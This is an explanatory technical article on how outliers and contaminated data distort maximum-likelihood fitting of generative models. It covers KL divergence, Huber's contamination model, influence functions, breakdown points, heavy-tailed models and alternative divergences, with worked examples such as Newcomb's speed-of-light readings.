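# How outliers in training data distort maximum-likelihood fitting of generative models

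## What maximum-likelihood training does, and what counts as an outlier

A generative model learns from examples to assign probabilities to possible data points or to produce new ones. Language models and image generators are generative models, and so is a bell curve fitted to a list of heights. Most generative models learn by maximum likelihood or a closely related method. Maximum-likelihood training searches for the parameter values that make the training data most probable. A few outliers, which are training points that fit poorly with the rest, can distort the whole model.

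For real-valued data, the probability of any exact value is usually zero, so models use a density instead. A density is a function that is never negative, whose total area is one, and whose area over an interval is the probability of landing in that interval. A familiar example is the normal or Gaussian distribution, N(μ, σ²), with mean μ and variance σ². Because the total area must be one, raising the density around an outlier means lowering it somewhere else. A neural network's raw output doesn't generally meet these requirements. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the output must first be made positive, for example with an exponential, and then divided by its integral over the whole space. For most high-dimensional data nobody can compute that integral, and the main families of generative model differ largely in how they handle this problem.

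The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the densities at its points, if the points are independent. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take the logarithm, flip the sign and average. For a single point x this gives the negative log-likelihood, or log loss:

−log p_θ(x)

Here p_θ is the model's density and θ is the set of all its parameters. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. The loss grows slowly but without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Principles of Maximum Likelihood and Generative Learning* (Fioretto, 2026) describes the result as a pressure against "holes" in the learned distribution where data occurred.

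### Why a low log loss means a low KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model is from the data. It is the expected log ratio of the data density to the model density, with the average running over the data:

KL(p ‖ p_θ) = E_p[log p(x) − log p_θ(x)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. To connect it with training, let p̂ be the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each of the N training points. For discrete data, splitting the logarithm gives

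KL(p̂ ‖ p_θ) = Σ p̂(x) log p̂(x) − Σ p̂(x) log p_θ(x)

The first sum does not contain θ, so it is constant during training. The second term, including its minus sign, is the average log loss over the training set. The same θ therefore minimises the whole expression and the average log loss.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads three times in five, and the model has one parameter, the probability of heads. When the parameter is 0.5, the average log loss is 0.693 and the KL divergence is 0.020. When it is 0.6, the loss falls to 0.673 and the divergence to zero. The difference between the loss and the divergence is 0.673 in both cases, which is the constant.

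For continuous data, the empirical distribution is a set of spikes with no density, and the "constant" is infinite. Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017), in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, still write it as a constant, which does not affect the minimisation. Lai and colleagues state a cleaner version as a lemma, starting from the true distribution p. The constant is then minus the entropy of p, and the average log loss on the training set is a sample estimate of the part that depends on θ.

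Every training point enters that average with the same weight, 1/N, and Futami and colleagues trace the method's sensitivity to outliers to this equal weighting. The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because the divergence is infinite if data occur where the model's density is zero, while placing density where data never occur only leaves less probability for other regions. Minimising KL in this direction therefore favours models that spread out to cover everything in the training set, including any points that should not be in it.

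Modern generative models follow this objective more or less closely, as Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, sets out family by family:

- Normalising flows, which turn simple noise into data through an invertible network, have an exact likelihood that training can maximise directly.
- Variational autoencoders, which generate data from a hidden code, maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because the exact value needs an integral over all possible codes.
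- Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, also rest on a lower bound but usually reweight its parts; Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that the common objectives are weighted integrals of such bounds over noise levels, and that uniform weights give back the plain bound.
- Autoregressive language models have an exact likelihood, which splits into one log loss per token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it.

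Generative adversarial networks train a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated samples from real data. They have no explicit density and don't use the likelihood.

### When the model is right, and when it isn't

Maximum likelihood has two advantages when the model family contains the true distribution. It is consistent, meaning that the fitted distribution converges on the true one as the data grow. It is also efficient, meaning that with plenty of data, the random error in the estimate is as small as any consistent method can make it. For a single parameter, Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 15* gives the estimate's variance as approximately 1/(n·I(θ)), where n is the number of data points and I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how much information one point provides about θ.

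Maximum likelihood estimates the centre of a normal distribution with the sample mean, whose variance is σ²/n. The median hardly moves when one point is extreme, but on clean normal data its variance is about 1.57σ²/n in large samples. Using the median to guard against outliers when there are none is therefore like discarding more than a third of the sample.

Both properties require that different parameter values give different distributions and that the number of parameters stay fixed as data arrive. In an example from Carnegie Mellon that violates the second condition, a machine measures blood sugar twice on each of n people. Each person has an unknown mean, so each new person adds a parameter, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the machine's error variance converges to half the true value. Deep networks violate the first condition, because swapping two hidden units along with their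 connections leaves the density unchanged, so the theorems' guarantees don't apply to a large model's parameters.

A model is misspecified when its family cannot represent the true data distribution, which is probably the usual case. Maximum likelihood still converges under fairly mild conditions, and Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) shows that the limit is the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, provided that member is unique. Statisticians call it the KL projection.

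Often this is a good answer. A Gaussian fitted to roughly bell-shaped data has about the right mean and spread. But "closest" here means closest in KL divergence, which differs from ordinary distance. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², the Stanford notes give the divergence as (μ₁ − μ₀)²/(2σ²), so doubling the separation between the means quadruples the divergence. At a separation of 20 standard deviations, it is 200.

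### Contaminated data

Outliers produce a particular kind of misspecification, and statisticians usually describe it with a mixture known as Huber's contamination model:

p = (1 − ε) p₀ + ε q

Here p₀ is the clean distribution, q is an unwanted one, and the contamination fraction ε is the share of the data that comes from q. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) gives a current statement of this contamination model, in which ε is below one half and the model family contains p₀ exactly. The family would therefore be well specified if the data were clean, and any misspecification comes from q.

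The analyst wants p₀, but the data come from p, and maximum likelihood converges to the KL projection of p. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. If ε is 1%, a dataset of a million points contains about ten thousand from q, and while the random error shrinks, the displacement stays. (A complementary analysis looks at vanishingly small contamination; its main tool is the influence function, the rate at which an estimate moves when a tiny amount of data appears at a given point.)

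No other method can recover p₀ exactly in every case either. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that consistent estimation is impossible under Huber's model when ε stays constant, because different clean densities can produce the same mixture. With ε at 1%, for example, a clean N(0, 1) plus one choice of q can give exactly the same p as a clean N(0.01, 1) plus another choice of q, so no amount of data could reveal which density was the clean one. This is a worst-case result, though, and the two means in the example differ by only 0.01. Fujisawa and colleagues stress that the location of q matters as well as its share, because contamination far out in the tails of the clean density is much easier to separate than contamination that overlaps with it.

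Using a single ε is a simplification too. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) gives the example of large biomedical datasets, which pool records from different institutions and years. There is no reason to expect the same error rate at every institution or in every year.

### Four kinds of outlier, one loss

An outlier, for the purposes of fitting, is a training point that the model family cannot explain well alongside the rest. The definition leaves its origin open, and the origins vary a lot. Suppose a group of hospitals pools blood-sugar readings to train a model:

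- A nurse slips a decimal point, which leaves one stray extreme value.
- A clinic reports in different units from everyone else, so several hundred readings form a tight cluster of wrong data well away from the others.
- Somebody plants false records in order to shift the model, which is deliberate poisoning.
- A patient in a diabetic crisis really does have a reading several times the normal level. This is a rare valid case, and perhaps the most important record in the dataset.

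The log loss depends on a point only through p_θ(x), so it doesn't matter where x came from. If the slipped decimal and the diabetic crisis both produce a reading of 500, they have the same loss and the same effect on the parameters. *Robust model training and generalisation with Studentising flows* (Alexanderson and Henter, 2020) points out that errors, uncommon but genuine behaviour and adversarial corruptions all have the same mathematical effect once they are in the data. Their effect on the fit depends on how many such points there are and where they lie.

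Yet an analyst would want to remove the slipped decimal, convert the clinic's readings, and keep the data from the patient in crisis. Those decisions require information from outside the loss, such as a record of which clinic sent each reading. Modeling q is rarely a solution because, as Fujisawa and colleagues observe, practitioners can usually describe clean data far more readily than outliers, which are unanticipated by definition.

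Poisoning also doesn't fit Huber's contamination model well, because the model draws bad points at random from a fixed q, whereas an attacker may look at the data first. *LARP* (2025), a paper on filtering data before training, uses a harsher assumption called strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it with arbitrary values. Those values needn't be extreme, so a planted record that looks ordinary may do harm without being an outlier.

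Whether a point is an outlier also depends on the model family. A value of 20 fits very badly with a single narrow Gaussian centred on zero, but it is unremarkable for a model with a second peak at 20.

### A two-cluster example

The problem appears even in one dimension. Suppose 99% of the data come from p₀ = N(0, 1) and 1% from q = N(20, 1), so ε = 0.01, and we fit a single Gaussian with free mean and variance. A sample of 10,000 points would have about 9,900 near 0, about 100 near 20, and almost certainly none between 5 and 15.

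A plot of this sample would clearly show two clusters, one around 0 and one around 20, but a single Gaussian has only one peak. The family of single Gaussians includes the clean distribution, N(0, 1), which is the answer the analyst wants. Maximum likelihood selects the Gaussian with the lowest average log loss over all 10,000 points. N(0, 1) has an average loss of about 1.4 on the points around 0 and about 201 on the points around 20.

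## How one extreme point moves a fitted model

In the two-cluster example, the 1% of points around 20 account for 59% of the average loss under the clean model, N(0, 1). Weighted by their shares of the data, the points around 20 contribute 2.01 nats and the points around 0 contribute 1.41, for a total of 3.42 (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural).

A single Gaussian can reduce this total by shifting towards the outliers or by widening, and the maximum-likelihood fit does both. Its mean moves only slightly, to 0.2, but its variance rises to 4.96, about five times too large, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 instead of 1. The average loss on the outliers drops from 201 to 41, while the average loss on the clean points rises from 1.42 to 1.82. The average over all points falls to 2.22 nats.

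### The score equation

At the maximum-likelihood estimate, a small change in any parameter leaves the average log loss flat. The score function expresses this condition point by point. It is the gradient of a single point's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters:

s(x; θ) = ∇_θ log p_θ(x)

The fitted parameters θ̂ make the scores of all n training points sum to zero:

s(x₁; θ̂) + s(x₂; θ̂) + … + s(xₙ; θ̂) = 0

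Every score has weight one in this sum, so if one point has a very large score, the other points' scores have to cancel it. This requires the parameters to move away from the values at which those other scores would sum to zero.

A Gaussian has two scores, one for each parameter:

- For the mean, the score is (x − μ)/σ².
- For the variance, it is ((x − μ)² − σ²)/(2σ⁴).

Setting the two sums to zero gives the sample mean and the average squared deviation from it. In the running example, when the model is N(0, 1), both scores average zero over the clean points. Over the outliers, the score for the mean averages 20 and the score for the variance averages 200. The outliers therefore account for all of the gradient that moves the fit away from N(0, 1), though they contribute 59% of the loss there.

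### The influence function

The score equation also shows how far a small amount of bad data moves the estimate. Suppose a fraction 1 − ε of the data follows the model with true parameters θ₀, and the remaining fraction ε sits at a single point x. The estimate θ_ε then solves

(1 − ε) E[s(X; θ_ε)] + ε s(x; θ_ε) = 0

where the expectation runs over the clean data. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives three terms. The first is −E[s(X; θ₀)], which is zero because the score averages zero at the true parameters. The second is the expected derivative of the score multiplied by the rate at which the estimate moves. The third is s(x; θ₀). When the model is correct, the expected derivative of the score equals minus the Fisher information I(θ₀), so the rate of movement is

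IF(x) = I(θ₀)⁻¹ s(x; θ₀)

This is the influence function of maximum likelihood, IF(x), and *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) gives the same formula for categorical data. The Fisher information doesn't depend on x, so the influence function varies with x only through the score. In a large sample of n points, adding one more at x moves the estimate by roughly IF(x)/n.

For the Gaussian, the formula gives

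- IF(x) = x − μ for the mean
- IF(x) = (x − μ)² − σ² for the variance

An outlier's effect on the fitted mean grows in proportion to its distance from the centre, and its effect on the fitted variance grows with the square of that distance. If σ = 1, a point 10 standard deviations out has an influence of 99 on the variance, and a point 20 standard deviations out has an influence of 399. Ordinary points can do little to offset this, because the lowest influence a point can have on the variance is −1, which occurs at the centre, so it would take 399 points there to cancel one point at 20 standard deviations.

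The formula assumes very small contamination, but it works well on the running example. With ε = 0.01, it predicts a mean of 0.2, which is exact, and a variance of 5.00, compared with the true value of 4.96. The small error in the variance arises because the fitted mean moves slightly towards the outliers.

An estimator's gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of its influence function over all x. *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) gives the standard criterion, which calls an estimator "B-robust" (B for bias) if this value is finite. The influence function of maximum likelihood is proportional to the score, so maximum likelihood is B-robust only if the score is bounded. *Robust inference for nonlinear regression models from the Tsallis score* (2020) concludes that maximum likelihood is in general not B-robust. For a Gaussian, maximum likelihood fails the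 criterion for both parameters.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point, a cruder measure, is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate useless, for instance by sending it to infinity. Davies and Gather (2005) credit the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the simplified version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s.

A single bad point can move the sample mean to any value, whatever the other n − 1 values are. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which goes to zero as the sample grows. Loh (2023) shows the same problem in *Robust statistics* using Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution q. If the clean mean is zero, the contaminated mean is ε times the mean of q, which can be arbitrarily large. One point can also make the fitted variance arbitrarily large, so maximum likelihood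 with a Gaussian has an asymptotic breakdown point of zero.

The median has a breakdown point of one half, meaning that it stays within the range of the good points as long as they make up more than half the data. No sensible estimate of a centre can do better, because once most of the points are bad, nothing in the data distinguishes them from the good ones.

A breakdown point of zero describes the worst case, where outliers can be arbitrarily far away. Pixel intensities and exam marks have fixed limits, so outliers can move their mean only by a limited amount. For example, if every value in an image dataset lies between 0 and 255 and 1% of the values are wrong, the mean can move by at most 2.55.

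The influence function is limited because it describes only the effect of vanishingly small contamination. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* constructs a class of estimators that, under certain conditions, have the same influence function as maximum likelihood. The paper therefore uses maximum bias to measure their robustness, meaning the largest error that a given fraction of bad data can cause.

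### Fruit flies and the speed of light

In 1998, Basu and colleagues introduced the density power divergence, an alternative to KL that gives less weight to improbable points. Their paper used two small real datasets, the first from an experiment on fruit flies. For each of 34 males, researchers counted the daughters with a particular kind of genetic damage. Twenty-three males had none, seven had one, three had two, and one had 91.

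A natural model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, with one parameter, the average rate λ. Its score is x/λ − 1 and its Fisher information is 1/λ, so its influence function is x − λ, which is linear like that of the Gaussian mean. The maximum-likelihood rate is the sample average, and including the extreme male raises it from 13/33 = 0.394 to 104/34 = 3.06.

At a rate of 0.394, the 33 ordinary males have a combined loss of about 27 nats, and the male with 91 affected daughters has a loss of about 408, which is 94% of the total. Raising the rate to 3.06 reduces his loss to about 224 nats, but that still corresponds to a probability of around 10⁻⁹⁷. The new rate also fits the other males poorly. It is higher than every one of their counts, and it predicts that only one or two males would have no affected daughters, when 23 had none.

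The second dataset contains Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements of the time light took to travel a known distance. RDocumentation's *newcomb* lists all 66 readings as deviations, in billionths of a second, from a reference time of 24.8 millionths of a second. Sixty-four lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44.

A Gaussian fitted to the 64 ordinary readings has a mean of 27.75 and a standard deviation of 5.04. Adding the two low readings lowers the mean to 26.21 and raises the standard deviation to 10.66. They are 3% of the data but account for 76% of the fitted variance, and the reading of −44 alone accounts for 66%.

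If the fitted Gaussian is used to generate new readings, about 27% of them would fall outside the range from 16 to 40, compared with just under 2% for the Gaussian fitted without the two low values. If the −44 had been −1,000, perhaps through a typing error, the fitted mean would have been 11.7, lower than all the ordinary readings.

Removing outliers doesn't make the remaining data accurate. RDocumentation gives the modern value on this scale as 33.02, more than five units above the mean of the 64 ordinary readings. That gap is many times larger than random variation would explain, so most of Newcomb's readings probably share a systematic error. A method that looks only for points that disagree with the majority can't detect an error that most of the points share.

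### How the tails of the model change the influence

The examples so far use the Gaussian and Poisson distributions, whose probabilities fall off very fast far from the centre. A different family has a different score, and therefore a different influence function, even when it is also fitted by maximum likelihood. Alexanderson and Henter compare three distributions by how outliers affect each one's estimate of the centre.

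The Gaussian's log density falls with the square of the distance from the centre, so its score for the centre grows without limit as a point moves away. The Laplace distribution has density exp(−|x − μ|/b)/(2b), where μ is its centre and b is its scale. Its log density falls linearly on either side of the centre, so the score is +1/b for every point above the centre and −1/b for every point below it, however far away. The scores sum to zero when equal numbers of points lie on each side, so the maximum-likelihood centre is the median.

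Student's t distribution has heavier tails still. Its density falls off as a power of the distance, and a parameter ν, the "degrees of freedom", controls how heavy the tails are: a small ν gives heavy tails, while a very large ν gives almost exactly a Gaussian. For a t distribution with scale σ, the score for the centre is

(ν + 1)(x − μ) / (νσ² + (x − μ)²)

Close to the centre, this score rises with distance, much as the Gaussian score does. It peaks at a distance of σ√ν and then declines towards zero. With ν = 4 and σ = 1, the score peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2 and falls to 0.25 at a distance of 20. A point at 20 therefore affects the fitted centre only as much as a point at 0.2. Statisticians call an influence function of this shape redescending, and it makes the fit nearly ignore gross outliers.

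Newcomb's readings show how much difference this makes. The table gives the maximum-likelihood fit of each family to the 64 ordinary readings and to all 66. The scale is the standard deviation for the Gaussian, b for the Laplace and σ for Student's t, so scales are best compared within a row. The last column gives the share of samples from the 66-reading fit that would fall outside the range from 16 to 40.

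| Family | Centre: 64 readings | Centre: all 66 | Scale: 64 readings | Scale: all 66 | Samples outside 16–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 27.75 | 26.21 | 5.04 | 10.66 | 27% |
| Laplace | 27.5 | 27.0 | 3.91 | 5.30 | 11% |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | 27.56 | 27.49 | 4.07 | 4.51 | 6% |

The two low readings move the Gaussian's centre by 1.54, the Laplace's by 0.5 and Student's t's by 0.07. They increase the scales by 111%, 36% and 11% respectively. The Laplace scale is the average absolute distance from the median, so an outlier's influence on it grows without limit in proportion to distance. This growth is slower than that of the Gaussian variance, which is quadratic.

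Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, studied estimates of a centre that minimise a total penalty, where each point's penalty depends on its distance from the centre. If the penalty is symmetric and its slope is bounded and never decreases, the breakdown point is one half. The Laplace distribution meets these conditions. The result also holds when the slope returns to zero at large distances, as long as the penalty keeps growing. This includes Student's t, whose penalty grows with the logarithm of the distance.

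Whether maximum likelihood is robust therefore depends on the model family. It is not robust for the Gaussian and other light-tailed families, but for the centre of a Laplace or t distribution of known scale, it has a bounded influence function and the highest possible breakdown point.

If the clean data are Gaussian, however, a heavy-tailed model uses them less efficiently and generates too many extreme samples. In the table, the t distribution places 6% of its samples outside the range of the ordinary readings, far fewer than the Gaussian fitted to contaminated data but about three times as many as the one fitted to clean data. The t distribution's loss is also not convex as a function of its centre, so an optimiser that starts at a poor initial value may settle on a cluster of outliers.

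If the analyst fixes the tail parameter ν in advance, the influence is bounded for both the centre and the scale. *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator* proves that estimating ν from the data makes the influence on both ν and the scale unbounded, because the score for ν contains the logarithm of the squared distance, which grows slowly but without limit. Even then, the influence on the centre remains bounded if the data are symmetric.

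People who train neural networks also often limit the effect of extreme points by gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set size. Alexanderson and Henter liken this to the Laplace case, since both cap an outlier's effect. But clipping can make the fit converge on the wrong answer even when the data are clean and the model family is correct, because the maximum-likelihood solution is where the true gradients average zero, and the clipped gradients will generally average zero somewhere else. They prefer to build heavy tails into the model itself, as they do for normalising flows, because maximum likelihood then keeps its guarantees whenever the family contains the true distribution.

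### Neural networks with different error distributions

The same analysis applies to networks that predict a number y from an input x. Such a network becomes a probability model for y once we assume a distribution for the errors around its predictions. Minimising the mean squared error, the usual training method, is maximum likelihood with Gaussian errors. Ghosh and Jana (2026) derived the influence functions for these networks in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, holding the inputs fixed and adding a small amount of contamination to one of the outputs.

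In their formula, a bad output's influence on the network's weights depends partly on the score of its error, the same quantity as in the one-dimensional examples. It also depends on how sensitive the network's prediction at that input is to each weight, relative to how tightly the rest of the training data constrain those weights. A wrong output therefore distorts the weights more when few other training points constrain the same part of the network.

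With Gaussian errors, the influence on the weights grows linearly with the size of the error, and the influence on the estimated error scale grows quadratically, as for the mean and variance of a single Gaussian. Ghosh and Jana then consider all error distributions with a log-concave density (one whose logarithm curves downwards, as the Gaussian's does). They prove that, within this class, the influence on the weights and predictions is bounded only if the density has exponential tails. The Laplace distribution has such tails, and so does the logistic distribution, which looks like a Gaussian near its centre. Student's t isn't log-concave, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

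Changing the errors from Gaussian to logistic, with the scale fixed, is therefore enough to bound the influence on the weights without changing the architecture. The result extends to networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero. However, the influence on the error scale is unbounded for every distribution in the class.

A model usually has to learn its scale, and Ghosh and Jana also prove that maximum likelihood then has a breakdown point of zero for every distribution in the class, including the logistic. They count a fit as broken if either the predictions or the error scale goes to infinity.

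A one-dimensional example shows how a bounded influence function can coexist with a zero breakdown point. Suppose 99 readings are exactly 0 and one is 1,000,000, and the model is a logistic distribution. If its scale is fixed at 1, the fitted centre is about 0.02. If the scale is free, the outlier raises the scale to about 10,000. At that scale, the 99 readings constrain the centre only weakly, and it moves to about 200. Moving the outlier ten times further away makes both the scale and the centre ten times larger. With Laplace errors, the scale would still grow without limit, but the centre would stay at 0, because the fitted centre is the median, which doesn't depend on the scale.

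Points with unusual inputs, which statisticians call leverage points, are a separate problem because they can greatly change the fitted function. Ghosh and Jana note that training on the mean absolute error, which corresponds to Laplace errors with a fixed scale, has a breakdown point of zero when the data contain leverage points. Even with a bounded score, which limits the effect of a wrong output, the prediction at an extreme input can depend very strongly on the weights.

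It is also unclear how far these formulas apply to large networks. Ghosh and Jana work with the whole data distribution and assume that the model is correct before contamination. Other researchers have estimated the influence of individual training points in trained deep networks, where the loss isn't convex and the optimiser may not reach a minimum. Ghosh and Jana report no consensus on how to interpret those estimates. The theory is therefore a better guide to which error distributions make a network sensitive to outliers than to how far a particular training example will move the fit.

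## Why a small contaminated fraction changes the KL divergence so much

The influence function describes the effect of vanishingly small contamination. When bad data make up a fixed fraction ε of the training set, maximum likelihood instead converges to the KL projection of the contaminated distribution, p = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq, onto the model family. For a Gaussian model, this projection has a simple formula.

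### Fitting a Gaussian to contaminated data

Suppose the clean data follow N(0, 1) and the outliers follow N(d, 1), so that d is the distance between the two clusters. As the score equation showed, maximum likelihood gives a Gaussian the mean and variance of its data. For the contaminated mixture, these are:

- μ = εd
- σ² = 1 + ε(1 − ε)d²

In the second formula, the 1 is the variance within each cluster, and the other term comes from the gap between the clusters. Because that term contains d², a contamination fraction of about 1/d², or one point in 400 at d = 20, doubles the variance.

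With ε = 0.01 and d = 20, the formulas give the mean of 0.2 and variance of 4.96 from the running example. This Gaussian describes neither cluster well. About 18% of its samples fall more than 3 units from zero, compared with 0.3% of the clean data. Fewer than one in a billion fall above 15, where the outliers are. A reading of 5 is five standard deviations from the mean under the clean model but only 2.2 under the fitted one, so a detector that takes its threshold from the fit may miss such a reading.

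The fitted model's average loss on clean points is about 0.41 nats higher than that of N(0, 1), so it gives a typical clean point about two-thirds of the density that N(0, 1) does. The loss rises by about 0.80 nats for a point at the centre but falls for a clean point three standard deviations out. Averaged over the whole dataset, the higher loss on clean points adds 0.40 nats per point, while the lower loss on outliers subtracts 1.60.

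The fit worsens slowly as the outliers move further away. At d = 200, the fitted variance is 397, and the average log-likelihood of clean points falls by about 2.5 nats. This drop grows with the logarithm of d, whereas the loss that the outliers would have under the clean model grows with d².

Collecting more data makes the distortion more certain. A sample of 100 points has a 37% chance of containing no outliers, in which case the fit is close to N(0, 1). With 1,000 points, the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000.

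### A log ratio with no upper limit

The KL divergence from the contaminated data to the clean model, KL(p ‖ p₀), is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the data. Near zero, where almost all the clean points lie, the ratio is 0.99 and its logarithm is about −0.01. At x = 20, the contaminated density is about 10⁸⁵ times the clean density. The logarithm reduces this to 195, which is still large enough for 1% of the data to supply practically the whole divergence:

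0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × 195.4 ≈ 1.94 nats

If the outliers move from 20 to 40, the divergence rises to 7.94. It has no upper limit for any ε above zero, however small, because the outliers can always be further away. With a heavy-tailed clean model such as Student's t, the log ratio grows much more slowly with distance, but it still has no upper limit.

In the extreme case, a model gives zero density to a region that contains data, and the divergence is infinite. Suppose an analyst models waiting times as uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. If 999 recorded times are below 10 minutes and one faulty record shows 500, every θ below 500 has infinite loss. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses θ = 500, which makes the density over the first 10 minutes about a fiftieth of what it would have been without the error.

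### The same contamination under four divergences

Other measures of the difference between two distributions hardly register the same outliers. Three common ones are:

- Reverse KL, KL(p₀ ‖ p), which averages the log ratio over the model's distribution instead of the data's.
- Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.
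- Squared Hellinger distance, which is half the integral of (√p − √p₀)² and lies between 0 and 1.

Under Huber's contamination model, the training density is p = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq, where p₀ is the clean density and q is the outlier density. The fraction ε limits reverse KL, squared Hellinger distance and total variation, wherever the outliers are. Since p(x) is at least (1 − ε)p₀(x), the ratio p₀(x)/p(x) is at most 1/(1 − ε), and reverse KL is at most −log(1 − ε). The same inequality limits squared Hellinger distance to 1 − √(1 − ε), or roughly ε/2 for small ε. Total variation is at most ε because p − p₀ equals ε(q − p₀).

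The table compares the contaminated data with two models: the clean distribution and the Gaussian that maximum likelihood selects.

| Divergence | Clean model, N(0, 1) | Maximum-likelihood fit, N(0.2, 4.96) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.94 | 0.74 |
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | 1.21 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.37 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.005 | 0.14 |

Only forward KL is lower for the distorted model. The other three favour the clean model by a wide margin.

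Total variation has a practical meaning that makes the contrast clearer. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, it is the amount by which the best possible test reduces the total error, the sum of the two error probabilities, below 1. A distance of 0.01 means that someone who sees a single draw can hardly do better than guess whether it came from the clean or the contaminated distribution. Forward KL is large anyway because, on the rare occasions when the draw is an outlier, the evidence against the clean model is overwhelming. (The limit on total variation is also the motivation for loss truncation, a way of training language models that ignores the examples with the highest loss.)

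The direction of the KL divergence matters because forward and reverse KL weight the same log ratio differently. Forward KL gives the region around 20 a weight of 1%, the share of data there. Reverse KL weights it by the probability that N(0, 1) produces a value there, which is below 10⁻⁸⁰.

### Is reverse KL robust in general?

A low divergence at the clean model isn't enough to make an estimator robust, because another model might have a lower divergence. In the running example, the Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL is almost exactly the clean model, N(0, 1).

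More generally, the best reverse-KL fit can't move arbitrarily far from the clean data. A Gaussian far from the clean data can overlap only with outliers, which have total probability ε, so its reverse KL is at least about −log ε. The clean model's reverse KL is at most −log(1 − ε), which is smaller whenever ε is below one half.

Published results support this, though with weaker guarantees. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (Wang and Tan, 2021) proves that, if ε is small enough, minimising reverse KL or squared Hellinger keeps the error in a Gaussian's mean and covariance to order √ε, whatever the outliers look like. For total variation the error is of order ε, which is a much stronger guarantee when ε is small. Forward KL does not meet the proof's conditions. The proof also shows that reverse KL has a breakdown point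 of at least about 5%. *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) obtains about 37% for a wider range of models, under conditions on the densities.

Wang and Tan also computed the error in the mean as a contaminating cluster containing 10% of the data moved from 0 to 10. The error kept growing under forward KL, but under reverse KL and Hellinger it rose at first and then fell to nearly zero. Outliers at a moderate distance therefore distort reverse KL and Hellinger fits more than extreme outliers do, because the moderate ones overlap with the clean data.

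However, reverse KL is infinite when the model gives density to a region where the data have none. Suppose the clean data follow N(0, 1) but a faulty sensor records nothing above 2, which removes 2.3% of the values. Deleting so few good points has little effect on forward KL, which is only 0.023 from the remaining data to N(0, 1), but it makes reverse KL infinite for every Gaussian. Adding a few bad points has little effect on reverse KL, wherever they lie. Total variation and Hellinger distance stay small whether a few points are added or removed.

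Every finite sample has gaps like this. Ghosh and Basu (2017), in *Improvements in the Small Sample Efficiency of the Minimum S-Divergence Estimators*, point out that for count data, reverse KL is undefined if any possible count is missing from the sample. In the fruit-fly data, no male had exactly three affected daughters, but every Poisson distribution with a positive rate gives that count some probability. Reverse KL is therefore infinite at every such rate and can't be used to choose between them. To fix this, Ghosh and Basu replace the infinite term with a finite penalty for empty counts.

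Reverse KL can also have several local minima. In the running example, one lies at the outlier cluster, at about N(20, 1), where the divergence is 4.61. That is far higher than the 0.01 at the clean model, but an optimiser that starts near 20 will stay there. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) gives a more balanced example, in which a single Gaussian approximates a distribution with peaks at −3 and 3. Forward KL has one solution, centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.04, while reverse KL has a solution at each peak.

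Ignoring a small cluster is harmful if its data are valid. If the points at 20 were patients in diabetic crisis, the reverse-KL fit would leave them out just as it leaves out typing errors. Huszár argues in *How to Train your Generative Models* that reverse KL can still be worthwhile when the aim is to produce natural-looking samples, because the model avoids implausible outputs even though it misses some plausible ones. Reverse KL is a poor choice for a model that has to recognise rare cases.

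### The residual adjustment function

Unlike KL divergence, Hellinger distance is always finite, even when one distribution gives zero probability to outcomes that the other allows. *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models* (Beran, 1977) showed that minimizing the Hellinger distance between the model and the data is as efficient as maximum likelihood in large samples when the model is correct. It also limits the effect of small departures from the model. The median is robust too, but it loses efficiency.

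Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, explained how both properties are possible. The explanation starts from the Pearson residual, which measures the relative excess of data over model at each point:

δ(x) = p(x)/p_θ(x) − 1

It is −1 where there are no data, 0 where the data match the model, and 99 where the data are 100 times as dense as the model predicts. For a large class of divergences, the fitted parameters solve

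∫ A(δ(x)) s(x; θ) p_θ(x) dx = 0

where s is the score function and A is the residual adjustment function. Each divergence has its own A, scaled so that A(0) = 0 and its slope there is 1.

For forward KL, A(δ) = δ, so the residual enters the equation untransformed. Since δ·p_θ = p − p_θ and the score has mean zero under the model, the equation reduces to ∫ s(x; θ) p(x) dx = 0, which is the maximum-likelihood score equation for the whole data distribution.

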